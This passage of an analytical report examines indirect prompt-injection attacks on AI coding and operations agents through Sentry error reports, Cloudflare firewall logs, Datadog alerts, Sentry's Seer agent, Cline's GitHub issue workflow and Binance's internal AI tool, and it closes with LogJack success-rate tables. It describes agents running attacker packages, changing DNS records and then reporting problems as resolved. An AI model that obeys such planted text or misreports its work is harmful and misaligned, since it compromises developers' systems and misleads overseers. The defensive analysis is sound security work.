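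Old and new flaws can also occur in the same attack. The Hacker News' *Claude Code and Gemini CLI Flaws Let a GitHub Issue Reach CI* (2026) reports on work that Novee Security presented in August. An issue from an account with no special privileges was enough to run code on the machines behind Anthropic's and Google's own coding-agent repositories. In OpenAI's repository, it could hijack the agent's next run. The vendors have patched both resulting CVEs. The more serious one, a command injection in Google's Gemini CLI, had the maximum severity score of 10.

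A maintainer can fix a command injection and lose almost nothing, since the workflow can still print titles exactly as before. But narrowing an agent's token makes the agent less useful, because if it can read only the public library, it can't look in the company's private code to find out why a customer's program is failing.

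## Error reports and firewall alerts read by coding agents: Sentry, Datadog and Cloudflare

The agent in GitLost could read code and post comments. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor can do much more because they often work on a developer's own computer, where they edit files, install software and run commands with the developer's permissions. Developers also connect these agents to monitoring services so that they can read about a fault and repair it.

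When a Sentry customer's program fails, code inside it sends Sentry an error report that includes the error message and a record of what the program was doing. Engineers then read the reports and fix the causes.

### Why Sentry's key is public

Much of a modern website is code that the visitor's browser downloads and runs. If that code fails, the browser has the details, so it has to send the error report. The downloaded code therefore contains an address that directs the report to the right customer's project. Sentry calls this address, which includes a key, a Data Source Name (DSN).

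Sentry could not have kept this key secret, because the browser needs it and anyone can read the code their own browser has downloaded. Sentry instead limited what the key can do. According to its documentation page *Data Source Name (DSN)*, someone with the key can submit new reports but cannot read anything. Sentry acknowledges on the same page that "any user can send events to your organization with any information they want", but it calls such abuse rare and says customers can block addresses or replace the key.

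Sentry's *My DSN key is publicly visible is this a security vulnerability* says that a visible key is not a vulnerability. In the Sentry forum thread *DSN private/public*, someone answers the same question by saying that unwanted reports are the worst that can happen and that all analytics services have this problem.

This was a sound judgment while only engineers read the reports. A false report could waste an engineer's time, but an engineer would probably hesitate to follow instructions in an error report to install an unfamiliar program. Sentry's reassurance is also still correct about the data it covers, which is the data in the customer's Sentry account. The attack that Tenet Security described in June 2026 uses Sentry to reach the developer's computer and takes nothing from Sentry itself.

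### Agentjacking

Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent*, published on June 9, 2026, calls the attack "agentjacking". The researchers used public keys to send Sentry false error reports. They formatted the text so that part of it looked like Sentry's own advice on fixing the error when an agent read it through Sentry's MCP server. When a developer asked the agent to fix unresolved errors, the agent fetched the false report and followed the advice, downloading a code package from a public registry and running it.

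Developers install packages from that registry every day, so the step did not look strange. According to HEAL Security's *New Agentjacking Attack Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent to Run Code*, Tenet's package checked whether the computer held sensitive material, for example by measuring the size of files that store cloud settings, and sent the result to Tenet's server. A criminal's package could have taken the passwords and keys themselves, including those for the company's cloud accounts and private code.

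- **Who could write the text:** anyone who looked up the key in a website's code.
- **What brought it before the model:** a developer's request to fix unresolved errors, which made the agent fetch them from Sentry.
- **What the assistant had permission to do:** run commands on the developer's computer with the developer's own privileges.
- **How the effect left the system:** over the internet, in a message from the program that the agent had downloaded and run.
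- **Which older design decision had been safe until then:** publishing a key that can only submit error reports, on the understanding that engineers would read them.

### What the June figures count

Tenet reported three figures, which are easy to run together: 2,388 organizations, more than 100 agents, and a success rate of 85 percent.

Tenet found usable keys for the 2,388 organizations by searching website code, public code collections and internet-scanning services. Each organization would accept a false error report from a stranger. HEAL Security's article says that 71 of them were among the million most popular websites. The attack also needs a coding agent that reads those reports, and nobody has published how many of the 2,388 had one. Sentry intends its keys to be public, so almost any website that uses Sentry in the browser could be on such a list, and the total depends heavily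 on how widely Tenet searched. "Exposed" here means open to an attempt, not that anyone broke in.

The figure of more than 100 counts cases in which an agent ran Tenet's code. Tenet's summary refers to agents. Hackread's *Agentjacking* (2026) says they belonged to more than 100 organizations, including a technology company worth about $250 billion. *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (Muncaster, 2026) refers to "real-world targets". This figure is the most persuasive of the three because it suggests that the attack worked in companies' own installations as well as in a laboratory.

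It is less clear whether those companies had agreed to take part. Pinggy (2026) says they had, but Tenet describes the testing only as "controlled" in its summary. According to HEAL Security, the package labeled its messages to Tenet as a security scan, a label that would be most useful to someone who was not expecting them. If some companies did not know in advance, the test was more realistic, but Tenet also ran code on their computers without asking.

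The 85 percent is the share of attempts in which an agent ran the code. Muncaster applies it to Claude Code, Cursor and Codex together, whereas Callahan (2026), in *Agentjacking*, applies it to Claude Code alone. Neither gives the number of attempts. The rate probably comes from Tenet's own test machines, because in a real company Tenet could detect only the agents that ran the code, not those that read the report and ignored it. It therefore estimates how often an agent runs the code after reading the planted text, so multiplying it by 2,388 would not give the number of likely victims.

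Even so, 85 percent is high, and the attack takes very little effort to try. Muncaster notes that an attacker could send the same text to thousands of projects at once. This might be worthwhile even if only a small proportion of customers have connected an agent.

Tenet also gave some agents detailed instructions to ignore untrusted data, and they still ran the code. "You cannot fix this with a better prompt," the company wrote, as quoted by Callahan. The planted text looked like Sentry's advice, so the agents may not have classified it as untrusted.

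Pinggy writes that most of the failed attempts involved agents that asked for confirmation before running an unfamiliar command. No other account confirms this. If Pinggy is right, the models tried to follow the planted instruction in those cases too, and only a product setting stopped the command from running.

### A firewall alert that changed a company's domain

In August, Tenet extended the work to firewall alerts and a second monitoring service. It presented the results as "Ghostjacking" at the DEF CON hacking conference in Las Vegas on August 9.

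Cloudflare's network sits between many websites and their visitors. Its firewall blocks requests that look like attacks and records them for the customer's security staff. The record includes the User-Agent field, which Tenable had used to attack Google's log summaries. SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* describes how Tenet sent a request that the firewall would block, with text resembling a security finding in that field. When an analyst asked an agent to review the blocked requests, the agent treated the text as a real finding and tried to fix it by changing the company's DNS records.

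These records tell browsers and mail servers which machines handle a domain's traffic. The altered records could let an attacker receive the company's web traffic and email. The agent then reported the problem as resolved.

SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* quotes Tenet as saying, "Every request had already been blocked. The domain was taken over anyway." Cloudflare's firewall kept the requests from reaching the website, as designed, but blocking them also placed their text among the records that an analyst was most likely to ask an AI agent about.

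Unlike most of the attacks in earlier sections, which stole data, this one did its harm by changing a setting. A threat model that covers only data leaks would miss it.

The attack succeeded nine times out of ten against Claude Code, which was running Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 model according to SC Media. The published accounts do not give the number of trials. If there were ten, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55 percent to nearly 100 percent. PointGuard AI's *GhostJacking Turns Trusted Security Alerts Into Agent Commands* (2026) stresses that all the attacks reported in August were laboratory tests. The rate may differ for other models and other wording. A later section compares it with the results of LogJack, a separate test of the same model.

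Tenet used AI to help prepare the attack. It set up one AI session as the attacker and another as the target, and the attacker revised its text based on the target's refusals. Cato's researchers used agents in a similar way to develop ReLeak.

### How many companies could be affected

SC Media reports that Tenet found at least 48 organizations, including six in the Fortune 500, with a Cloudflare set-up that might be susceptible. Other articles give far larger numbers. Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* (2026) opens by saying that half of the Fortune 500 are vulnerable. The closest figures in the article are that 42 percent of those companies use Cloudflare and 48 percent use Datadog. A company can use either service without connecting an agent to it.

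Callahan (2026) says in *Agentjacking at DEF CON 34* that about 27 percent of the Fortune 1000 were exposed through Cloudflare's MCP connection. That would be around 270 companies, which is hard to reconcile with a total of 48 organizations. The figure of 48 seems safest because it refers to a particular set-up. Even those organizations were only potentially susceptible.

It is also uncertain how much of that set-up Cloudflare recommends. Infosecurity Magazine says the attack worked on the company's own recommended configuration. SecurityWeek describes the configuration as blocking bad requests and logging them word for word, which is good practice for a firewall. The attack also needed an agent with permission to change DNS records, and SC Media says the agent in the demonstration read the logs through one MCP connection and got that permission through another. None of these articles shows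 Cloudflare advising customers to give both connections to an agent that reviews strangers' requests.

### Datadog's public keys

Datadog collects logs, errors and performance figures from its customers' software. Like Sentry, it uses a key placed in web pages so that browsers can send it records. Tenet found more than 2,700 of these keys in public, though one company may have several. As with Sentry, finding a key shows only that an outsider could submit false records.

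Tenet used such a key to plant a false alert that called for an urgent diagnosis. When an engineer asked Claude Code to check for errors, the agent read the alert and ran the command in it. Tenet's code then collected cloud credentials and other secrets from the engineer's environment and sent them out. The published accounts give no success rate for this attack.

| | Cloudflare | Datadog |
|---|---|---|
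| **Who could write the text** | Anyone who could send a request to the website | Anyone who found the key in a web page |
| **What brought it before the model** | An analyst's request to review blocked requests | An engineer's request to check for errors |
| **What the assistant had permission to do** | Read firewall logs and change DNS records | Read Datadog's records and run commands |
| **How the effect left the system** | In changed DNS records, which could redirect visitors and email | Over the internet, from the program that the agent ran |
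| **Which older design decision had been safe until then** | Recording blocked requests word for word, for analysts to read | Putting a key for submitting records in web pages, for engineers to read the results |

Deleting the false alert might not end such an attack. Infosecurity Magazine reports that an attacker could leave back doors in the agent's configuration, memory or tools and return through them later.

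### When one agent trusts another's finding

Sentry has its own AI agent, Seer, which analyzes errors and suggests causes. In another of the August demonstrations, a developer's coding agent, Cursor, queried Sentry about an error that Tenet had planted. Seer read the false report first and returned an analysis that presented the attacker's fix as Seer's own conclusion. Cursor relied on that analysis and ran the attacker's package.

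Four of the five facts are the same as in the June attack. The difference is that the model that acted on the text received it as another agent's finding. Tenet said this had turned one AI "into an insider that vouched for the attacker".

Seer's involvement makes the attack harder to defend against, because a summary can hide where its contents came from. Even if Cursor's makers had taught it to distrust the raw text of error reports, it might still trust Seer's analysis, which is not raw text and does come from Sentry. To prevent this, Sentry would have to mark everything Seer writes after reading a stranger's report as possibly influenced by that stranger, and Cursor would have to treat marked text as untrusted. Nearly all of Seer's output would be marked, because most of its work consists of reading such reports.

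A second agent could in principle check the first. It would do this better if it investigated the error independently, for instance by looking for the supposed fault in the code before accepting a fix. In Tenet's demonstration, neither agent managed to do so, and they passed the claim along.

### Why access controls found nothing to block

Access controls determine whether an account or program may perform an action. In the Sentry attack, every step was allowed. Sentry accepts reports from anyone who has the key. The developer had allowed the agent to read those reports and run commands. The package came from a registry that developers normally use, and it ran under the developer's account, which has permission to read the developer's files.

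Tenet calls this the "Authorized Intent Chain". It argues, as quoted by Hackread, that security systems look for unauthorized behavior and that "this attack contains none". Each step was authorized, but together the steps let a stranger run code on the developer's computer, which nobody had authorized. The controls checked only whose account was acting, so they could not stop the agent from becoming a confused deputy, with much wider permissions than Hardy's compiler had.

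Tenet describes the attack as invisible to every security control, including the software that companies install on staff computers to detect malicious programs, but this may not always be true. Tenet's package in the June tests only checked for sensitive material, whereas a program that copied a developer's passwords and sent them to an unknown server might attract more attention. Tenet also recommends blocking outbound network connections by default, a conventional control that works without recognizing the attack. Infosecurity Magazine quotes Tenet as saying that this "alone stops the attacker's download and the data leak".

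It would not have protected the Cloudflare customer, however, because an agent that manages Cloudflare has to be able to contact Cloudflare, and the harmful DNS change went over that same connection. An effective restriction in that case would be to let the agent that reviews blocked requests read the logs but not change DNS records.

### Who should fix it

Tenet reported agentjacking to Sentry on June 3, 2026. According to published accounts of Sentry's reply, which appear to come from Tenet, Sentry acknowledged the problem the same day but declined to fix the root cause, which it called "technically not defensible". HEAL Security adds that Sentry said the remedy belonged in software on the model's side. By June 12, according to Callahan, Sentry had added a filter that blocked one specific string from Tenet's test.

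The Next Web's *Agentjacking* criticizes the filter for treating the symptom. The criticism seems fair, because a filter for one string stops only people who copy Tenet's test exactly. Microsoft's early fix for Copilot Studio seems to have had the same limitation.

Sentry's larger argument is stronger. As Pinggy explains it, malicious text is hard to tell from genuine error messages that contain code. Real error reports are full of commands and file names, and some programs print advice about what to install when a component is missing. A filter strict enough to stop planted instructions would probably delete information that engineers need. Replacing the public key would not help for long either, because the website has to publish the new one.

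But Sentry does control how its MCP server presents the reports. Tenet's text could pass for Sentry's advice partly because its formatting reached the agent intact. Sentry could show outsiders' text without formatting and keep it clearly separate from its own guidance, much as output encoding keeps a customer's markup from running in a browser. This would not fix the problem completely, but it would make the imitation less convincing without discarding any reports. Sentry also makes Seer, so it cannot leave that part of the problem entirely to the makers of coding agents.

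Tenet argues that the fix belongs at the agent. In a statement to SC Media, its researchers call for software that watches what an agent is about to do and stops it before it acts. Tenet sells this kind of protection, and Riley (2026), in *Ex-Cisco researchers launch Tenet Security to lock down rogue AI agents*, reported the company's launch eight days after the agentjacking post appeared. The argument still has some force, because a coding agent may read from many services and a company cannot wait for each of them to make strangers' text harmless. Tenet says the same pattern occurs wherever an AI reads outside data that it trusts and can also act on it.

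Callahan instead blames the design of MCP, through which the agents received the reports. But an agent can have this problem without MCP. OpenClaw read its own logs directly, and a developer could paste a false report into an agent's chat box.

Tenet has also released agent-jackstop, a free set of configurations for Cursor and Claude Code. It blocks outbound connections by default, requires a person to approve every command, and prevents programs started by the agent from reading stored credentials. These rules are fixed and do not depend on judging the agent's intentions. The configurations also tell the agent to treat tool output as untrusted, although Tenet's own tests suggest that this adds little. Callahan points out that agent-jackstop covers only two agents and that it limits the damage from prompt injection but does not prevent it.

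Requiring approval for every command would have given the developer in the Sentry attack a chance to notice the unfamiliar package. But Capsule's objection about Salesforce's agents is stronger here, because a coding agent may run dozens of harmless commands while fixing one error.

Tenet reported the August findings to Cloudflare, Datadog and Sentry in June. SC Media, SecurityWeek and Infosecurity Magazine rely on Tenet for the three companies' positions. Tenet says the platforms acknowledge that they cannot fix the problem on their side. Tenet also says everything was "where fixable, fixed before this talk", but doesn't specify what each company changed, so customers cannot tell from these accounts whether agents now receive Cloudflare's logs or Datadog's alerts any differently.

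The three outlets quote no response from the agents' makers (Anthropic, OpenAI and Cursor's developer) to the attacks through error reports and alerts, even though Sentry had looked to the model's side for a remedy. Anthropic did fix a separate flaw that Tenet found in Claude Desktop, which had allowed a planted document to get data out of an isolated environment.

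## Two real attacks: the Cline package and the Binance theft

Researchers devised nearly all the attacks described so far and stopped once they had shown what was possible. In 2026, intruders with other aims attacked two organizations that had given an AI tool real permissions. In February somebody published an unauthorized version of Cline, a popular coding tool, and in October thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The public record on Cline is detailed, but there is little public information about what the AI tool did in the Binance theft.

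### A workflow that sorted issues

Cline is an open-source coding agent. Most people install it as an extension to a code editor such as Visual Studio Code (VS Code), but developers can also download a command-line version from npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. Although Cline is itself an AI product, the weakness was in the older software around it, namely GitHub's issue tracker and the automated jobs that build and publish each release.

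On December 21, 2025, Cline's maintainers added a GitHub Actions workflow in which Claude sorted new issues and wrote a first response. Adnan Khan, the security researcher who found the flaw, explains in *Clinejection* that anyone with a GitHub account could start the workflow by opening an issue. The workflow inserted the issue's title directly into Claude's prompt, and Claude could run shell commands on the temporary machine that GitHub provided for the job.

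This agent's configured permissions gave it less access than the agent in GitLost, which held a token for private repositories. Cline's *Post-mortem* states that the workflow could read the project's public code and write on issues, but could not change the code. Someone who reviewed only those settings might have concluded that the worst a stranger could do was make the agent post foolish comments.

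### How the workflow led to the release credentials

Building a program usually means downloading many packages that other people wrote. GitHub lets a project save time by keeping copies in a cache. Workflows that run on a project's main branch share one cache, and any of them can write to it, including a workflow whose author never set up caching.

Cline's nightly release job loaded packages from this cache. The same job held the tokens for publishing Cline on npm and on two marketplaces for editor extensions. An attacker who could run commands in the issue workflow could put altered packages in the cache, and when the release job loaded them, the attacker's code would run in a job that had the tokens. GitHub does not let a workflow directly overwrite a cached file, but Khan found that this protection was not enough. A change in GitHub's storage policy had weakened it a month before Cline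 added the workflow.

Cline used the tokens to publish nightly test versions, which few people install, but an attacker who stole them could also publish the ordinary versions. This was possible because the two marketplaces tie a token to a publisher, not to one extension, and because Cline published its nightly and ordinary command-line versions as the same npm package. According to Khan, Cline had recently celebrated five million installations, and many of those would have updated automatically.

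The workflow's GitHub permissions were accurate, but they did not cover the cache. A data-flow diagram with only the issue, the model and the comment would have looked safe. It also needed arrows from the workflow to the cache and from the cache to the release job.

Khan tested the first step on a copy of the repository. The agent, running Claude Opus 4.5, obeyed the planted instructions in every attempt, though he does not say how many he made.

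### Unanswered reports and a token that still worked

Khan reported the flaw on January 1, 2026, through GitHub's private reporting system and by email. He wrote to one of Cline's developers a week later, messaged the chief executive on January 18, and emailed the company again on February 7. He received only a ticket number. He published his findings on February 9, and within 30 minutes Cline removed the workflow and started replacing its publishing tokens.

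The next day, an anonymous person emailed Khan and claimed to have credentials that still worked for Cline's accounts on npm and Open VSX, one of the two marketplaces. Khan passed this on, and Cline replied on February 11 that it had replaced all its publishing tokens and that the old ones were no longer valid.

Cline's staff had deleted the wrong npm token, so the exposed one still worked. They then checked npm's management page for the organization, which showed no active tokens, but the page did not list the exposed token. At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on February 17, somebody used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line tool.

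Cline released a clean version about eight hours later and revoked the right token. *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* cites an estimate by the security company StepSecurity that the unauthorized version was downloaded roughly 4,000 times in that period. Automated build systems download packages too, so the number of people affected was probably smaller.

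Removing the workflow kept anyone else from getting in through an issue, but it did not disable a token that somebody had already copied, because npm accepts a valid token from whoever presents it. Cline needed to confirm that npm would refuse the old token, and an empty list on a management page was only indirect evidence of that. Cline now requires its staff to test the credential itself after replacing it. It has also stopped using long-lived npm tokens, so its release jobs no longer contain a permanent token that an intruder could copy.

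The five facts for Cline assume that the attacker got in through the issue workflow, which is likely but not proven:

- **Who could write the text:** anyone with a GitHub account.
- **What brought it before the model:** opening an issue, which started the workflow.
- **What the assistant had permission to do:** read the repository, write on issues, and run commands on a machine that shared a cache with the release job.
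- **How the effect left the system:** through the cache to the release job, and then in a package that somebody published with a stolen token.
- **Which older design decision had been safe until then:** sharing one cache among the project's workflows, on the understanding that strangers could not run code in them.

### When the attacker learned of the flaw

Cline describes how an attacker "could" have reached the token but doesn't say when the theft happened. Its account places the February 9 disclosure shortly before the unauthorized release on February 17, so a reader might infer that somebody saw Khan's post and acted on it.

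Khan's evidence points to an earlier date. After reporting the flaw, he regularly checked Cline's public build records for signs of exploitation. Between January 31 and February 3, the nightly release jobs failed in an unusual way that matched the traces left by a cache-attack tool Khan had published. He concluded that somebody had apparently tampered with the cache at least six days before he made the flaw public.

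The timing after the disclosure supports him. Anyone who first learned of the flaw from his post had about half an hour to use the workflow before Cline removed it. They would then have needed a release job to load the altered packages from the cache, which Cline stopped its release jobs from using that same day. The anonymous email came one day later. This might have been possible, but an earlier theft seems much more likely.

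If so, Khan's publication probably didn't cause the theft. It did get the workflow removed. The attacker may have found the flaw independently, since Aikido Security had publicly described the same kind of mistake in December.

How the attacker got in is less certain. Khan calls the issue workflow the most obvious route but says he cannot be sure. A summary of Snyk's *How Clinejection turned an AI bot into a supply chain attack* is more definite, describing an attacker who used a malicious issue title. Neither Khan nor Cline identifies an issue that contained the planted text.

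If the theft happened early, the attacker may also have had the tokens for the editor extensions for several days before Cline replaced them. Cline compared every release from December 21 to February 17 with its own records and found only one unauthorized release, version 2.3.0. The attacker's reason for doing nothing worse is unknown.

### How serious the release was

Cline describes the effect on users as low. Somebody had added one instruction to the package to install OpenClaw, the personal agent that Eye Security tested, but the rest of the program was identical to the previous version. Cline calls OpenClaw a legitimate project that "does not pose a security risk" and says that "no malicious code was delivered to any user".

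Others disagreed. OSV, a public database of software vulnerabilities, lists the same release twice, once under the neutral title "Unauthorized npm publish" (*GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7*, 2026) and once as "Malicious code in cline" (*MAL-2026-1380*, 2026). In *Cline CLI npm Package Compromised via Suspected Cache Poisoning Attack*, Gooding, at the security company Socket, accepted that OpenClaw is not malicious in itself but considered its broad access a risk to people who had not chosen to install it.

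Part of this dispute is about what "malicious" means. Cline judges this by what OpenClaw does, while the database entry applies the word to a package that installs software without the user's consent. Cline seems right that little harm resulted, since nobody has reported stolen data. Microsoft's security researchers saw only a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day.

Users escaped harm because of what the attacker chose to install, and none of Cline's safeguards limited that choice. The attacker could have used the same token to publish a program that copied developers' passwords. Snyk's heading fairly describes the attack as "Low severity — high potential blast radius."

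Cline had told Khan on February 10 that its production releases needed a maintainer's approval, which helped reduce the exposure. But that rule applied to Cline's own release process, and someone with a stolen token could publish directly to npm without that approval.

### How thieves reached Binance's wallets

Binance is the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. It keeps some of its funds in "hot" wallets, which are connected to the internet so that customers can withdraw money quickly. On October 29, 2026, thieves began emptying these wallets. Greig (2026), in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, reports that the FBI and the US Secret Service attribute the theft to a North Korean group. North Korea denies it, according to AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026), which carries a Reuters report. (The $8 billion is in Singapore dollars.)

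Binance published the first results of its investigation on November 3. Muncaster (2026), in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*, gives a detailed account, in which Binance refers to three engineers by letters:

| | What happened, according to Binance |
|---|---|
| **June** | Engineer A, who worked on the wallet systems, clicked on a malicious advertisement and downloaded a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program for installing other software. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the credentials. |
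| **September** | Engineer B interviewed for a job at a company that did not exist. The interviewers had B download an "assignment" containing malicious code onto a work computer. |
| **October 20** | Through B's computer, the attackers used an internal AI tool to compromise the computers of A and of Engineer C, who also worked on the wallets. On A's computer they found a token for deploying programs to Binance's servers. |
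| **October 29** | The attackers logged in to C's computer, used the credentials stolen from A, and deployed a program that started the theft. |

Binance handled the June break-in much better than Cline handled its token, because it replaced both the computer and the credentials. But the attackers had already learned who worked on the wallets.

The first transfers moved 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP in four minutes. Binance suspended withdrawals, but some transfers still went through. According to AsiaOne, the company had to build new procedures to revoke the authorizations the attackers had obtained, and the last unauthorized transfer came nearly four hours after the first. By then, or soon afterwards, Binance and others had frozen about $2.85 billion. Binance says it is repaying all affected customers.

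### What is not public about the AI tool

Binance lists "compromised internal AI tooling" among the attackers' techniques and says it has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls. The press accounts of its report do not explain what the tool was for, which model it used, what it could access, or whether anybody had to approve its actions.

The accounts therefore don't establish what kind of attack this was. The attackers may have made requests as Engineer B, and the tool may have handled those requests as it would the real engineer's. They may instead have altered the tool's software or planted text for it to read. Only planted text would be indirect prompt injection, and none of the accounts uses that term. The repair of the access controls suggests that the tool allowed too much, but that would fit any of these explanations.

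Binance may not know everything about the theft either. Its chief executive, Richard Teng, said the attackers used a self-destruct mechanism to remove their tools and traces as they went. Greig reports that the company first blamed one engineer's laptop and found the other breaches later.

Most of the five facts are consequently missing:

- **Who could write the text:** unknown, and there may have been no planted text. The attackers controlled an engineer's computer.
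- **What brought it before the model:** unknown.
- **What the assistant had permission to do:** unknown, except that it helped the attackers reach two more engineers' computers.
- **How the effect left the system:** in transfers from Binance's wallets, which the attackers started nine days later with stolen credentials.
- **Which older design decision had been safe until then:** unknown. It may have been an assumption that a break-in on one engineer's computer would not spread to colleagues who worked on the wallets.

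Some news coverage gives AI a larger role than this evidence supports. One headline is *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding* (Landymore, 2026), where "vibe coding" means letting an AI write most of a program. According to the article, Engineer A was trying to install an AI coding tool in June when the malicious advertisement appeared. But the tampered program was Homebrew, which people install for many reasons, and any of them could have fallen for the advertisement.

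Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, opens by saying that the attackers used the AI tool "to take control of the exchange's wallets". But the sequence given later in the article matches Muncaster's. The tool helped the attackers take over two developers' systems, and nine days later they used stolen credentials and a script to reach the wallets.

### Whether the AI tool was the only new element

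In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, chief executive of the security company Cybore, argues that the one real novelty was that the victim had an AI tool, not that the attacker had AI. The attack also relied on a tampered installer, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and a deployment permission that was too broad, and he says none of these required an AI model.

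Segal adds that people have asked for years what hackers can do with AI models, but seldom what they can do with a company's own AI tools. He calls the Binance theft the first large incident to raise that question in public. The Cline attack had raised it eight months earlier, on a far smaller scale.

His company sells software that looks for suspicious activity in video calls, so he has a commercial interest in fake interviews. But his argument about the AI tool does not obviously help him sell that software.

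Binance presents several of the other steps as unusually advanced. It says the malware was previously unknown and designed to avoid detection, and it calls the method of authorizing the transfers "advanced". To win Engineer B's trust, the fake recruiter shared a social media account with personal photos and videos, which Binance calls more deceptive than earlier approaches of this kind. A company that has lost $6.3 billion has a reason to emphasize its attackers' skill, though these claims may well be true. They also don't contradict Segal's main point, since a conventional technique can be well executed.

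The evidence that the attackers used AI of their own is weak. Landymore says it is unclear whether they generated the photos and videos with AI. Tom Robinson, a co-founder of the blockchain analysis company Elliptic, thought that the rapid laundering of the money was probably ordinary automation under human supervision, not an AI agent. Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, nonetheless emphasized attackers when he spoke at the Oxford Union in November. *Crypto industry hit by three or four hacks a day* (Ingham, 2026) reports him saying that there are three or four hacks a day as AI helps the people behind them. He may be right about the industry as a whole, but Binance could not work out from that which permissions its own tool should have.

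### What each attack would have needed without the assistant

Without Claude in the issue workflow, a stranger's issue title would have been text for Cline's maintainers to read. The attacker would have needed another way to run code in the project's workflows. Khan mentions getting harmful code accepted into the project, taking over a maintainer's account, or finding a workflow that handles contributions unsafely. Such unsafe workflows are common enough that the "hackerbot-claw" campaign exploited them several times within weeks of the Cline release. But neither Khan nor Cline mentions one in Cline's repository, and the other two routes take more effort than opening an issue.

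If the attacker did come in through the issue workflow, the assistant probably made that entry possible. Everything afterwards was conventional, and the shared cache, the overly powerful nightly tokens, the ignored reports and the mistake with the npm token would all have been problems without any AI.

Cline compares the arrangement to "giving every GitHub user shell access". Few maintainers would knowingly run a script that executed whatever commands a stranger typed, but an assistant that sorts issues sounds harmless even when it has the same permission. Sorting issues did not require shell access. Khan recommended limiting Claude to reading files and running a few GitHub commands, and Cline says any future automation of this kind will be read-only and have no shell.

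It is much harder to say what the Binance thieves would have done without the AI tool. They already controlled Engineer B's computer without it, and they had infected Engineer A's previous computer in June with only an advertisement. To reach A and C in October, they could have tried another advertisement, another fake interview, or a message from B's own account. Greig notes that North Korean hackers have attacked cryptocurrency companies for nearly a decade, and that the FBI blames the same group for a $1.4 billion theft from the exchange Bybit in 2025. A group with that record might well have reached A and C without the AI tool.

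But each of those alternatives would have taken time and given an engineer or Binance's security staff another chance to notice. Binance says it had already stopped 57 suspected North Korean attacks in 2026.

Conventional precautions could have stopped the theft before the AI tool mattered. Segal advises running unfamiliar code in a disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer that the user deletes afterwards, which he says "removes the entire attack". Tyler Reguly of the security company Fortra recommends tighter control over what employees can download and run on company laptops, though he concedes that developers' machines are among the hardest to lock down. A deployment token with fewer permissions on Engineer A's computer might also have helped, even after the attackers had reached it.

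How much the AI tool contributed depends mainly on whether it could reach computers that Engineer B could not. If so, it may have given the attackers access they couldn't have gotten by stealing from B alone. Otherwise, it may only have saved them time. Binance could settle the question by publishing what permissions the tool had on October 20.

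## How often models obey instructions planted in logs

The disclosures show that these attacks can work, but few show how often. Khan and Tenet gave success rates, but the number of attempts behind those rates is not public. Two studies from spring 2026 give proper counts for text planted in logs. One tested agents that could run commands, and the other tested assistants that only advise security staff.

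### LogJack

Programs usually log the input that caused a failure, so anyone who can trigger an error can write to the log. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) measured how often an agent reading such a log to find a fault would run a command planted there.

Shah, an independent researcher, wrote 42 test texts and stored them on Amazon's cloud platform amid realistic log content. Thirty-two contained a planted command, and the other ten were harmless. The 42 texts covered five kinds of record: application logs, error reports, output from automated builds, records of account activity, and logs from small cloud functions. The planted commands would have widened an account's permissions, copied data out, changed settings, created resources or run an attacker's code.

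Eight models each acted as a debugging agent, with three tools for reading records and two for running commands. The test software intercepted every command before it ran and ended the conversation at the first dangerous one. Shah ran each text five times under each of three sets of instructions. The "active" condition told the model that it could investigate and fix problems. The "passive" condition added that it should report its findings and not execute any fixes, while the "encouraged" condition told it to execute fixes directly. Each model faced 160 trials with planted commands in each condition.

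Under the main measure, a trial counts as a success for the attacker only if the model's first dangerous command matched the planted one word for word.

| Model | Ran the planted command (active) | Ran any dangerous command (active) | Ran a dangerous command on harmless logs (active) | Ran the planted command (passive) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% | 1.9% |
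| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% | 0% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0% | 0.6% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 4% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% | 0% |

Telling the models not to execute fixes worked very well for all of them except Llama. A company that only wants its logs explained can gain a lot by adding that instruction. It would gain more by removing the tools for running commands, because no model can run a command without them.

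Six of the planted texts were designed to make the agent run an attacker's code, the most serious outcome. Under the active condition, six of the eight models ran such code at least once, and Llama and Gemini did so in 29 of 30 trials. Neither Claude model did so under any condition.

Models resisted crude attacks more easily than plausible ones. In five trials of each, GPT-4o always refused one crude text and always obeyed a text that resembled a company's own repair procedure. Devstral explained why it obeyed one text by writing, "The resolution is documented in the logs." Gemini recognized one text as suspicious and removed the part of the command that would have sent data out, but ran the rest, which would have changed a live system's settings.

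Claude Opus 4.6 ran dangerous commands about as often on harmless logs as on logs with planted text, so some of its commands probably reflect a general readiness to intervene. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran none in 50 trials with harmless logs but 31 in 160 trials with planted text. It noticed the planted text in 72 percent of trials and never copied the command in it, yet the text seems to have affected what it did. Shah identified dangerous commands by pattern matching, an unvalidated method, so some of the 31 may have been reasonable steps in an investigation.

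### What the filters missed

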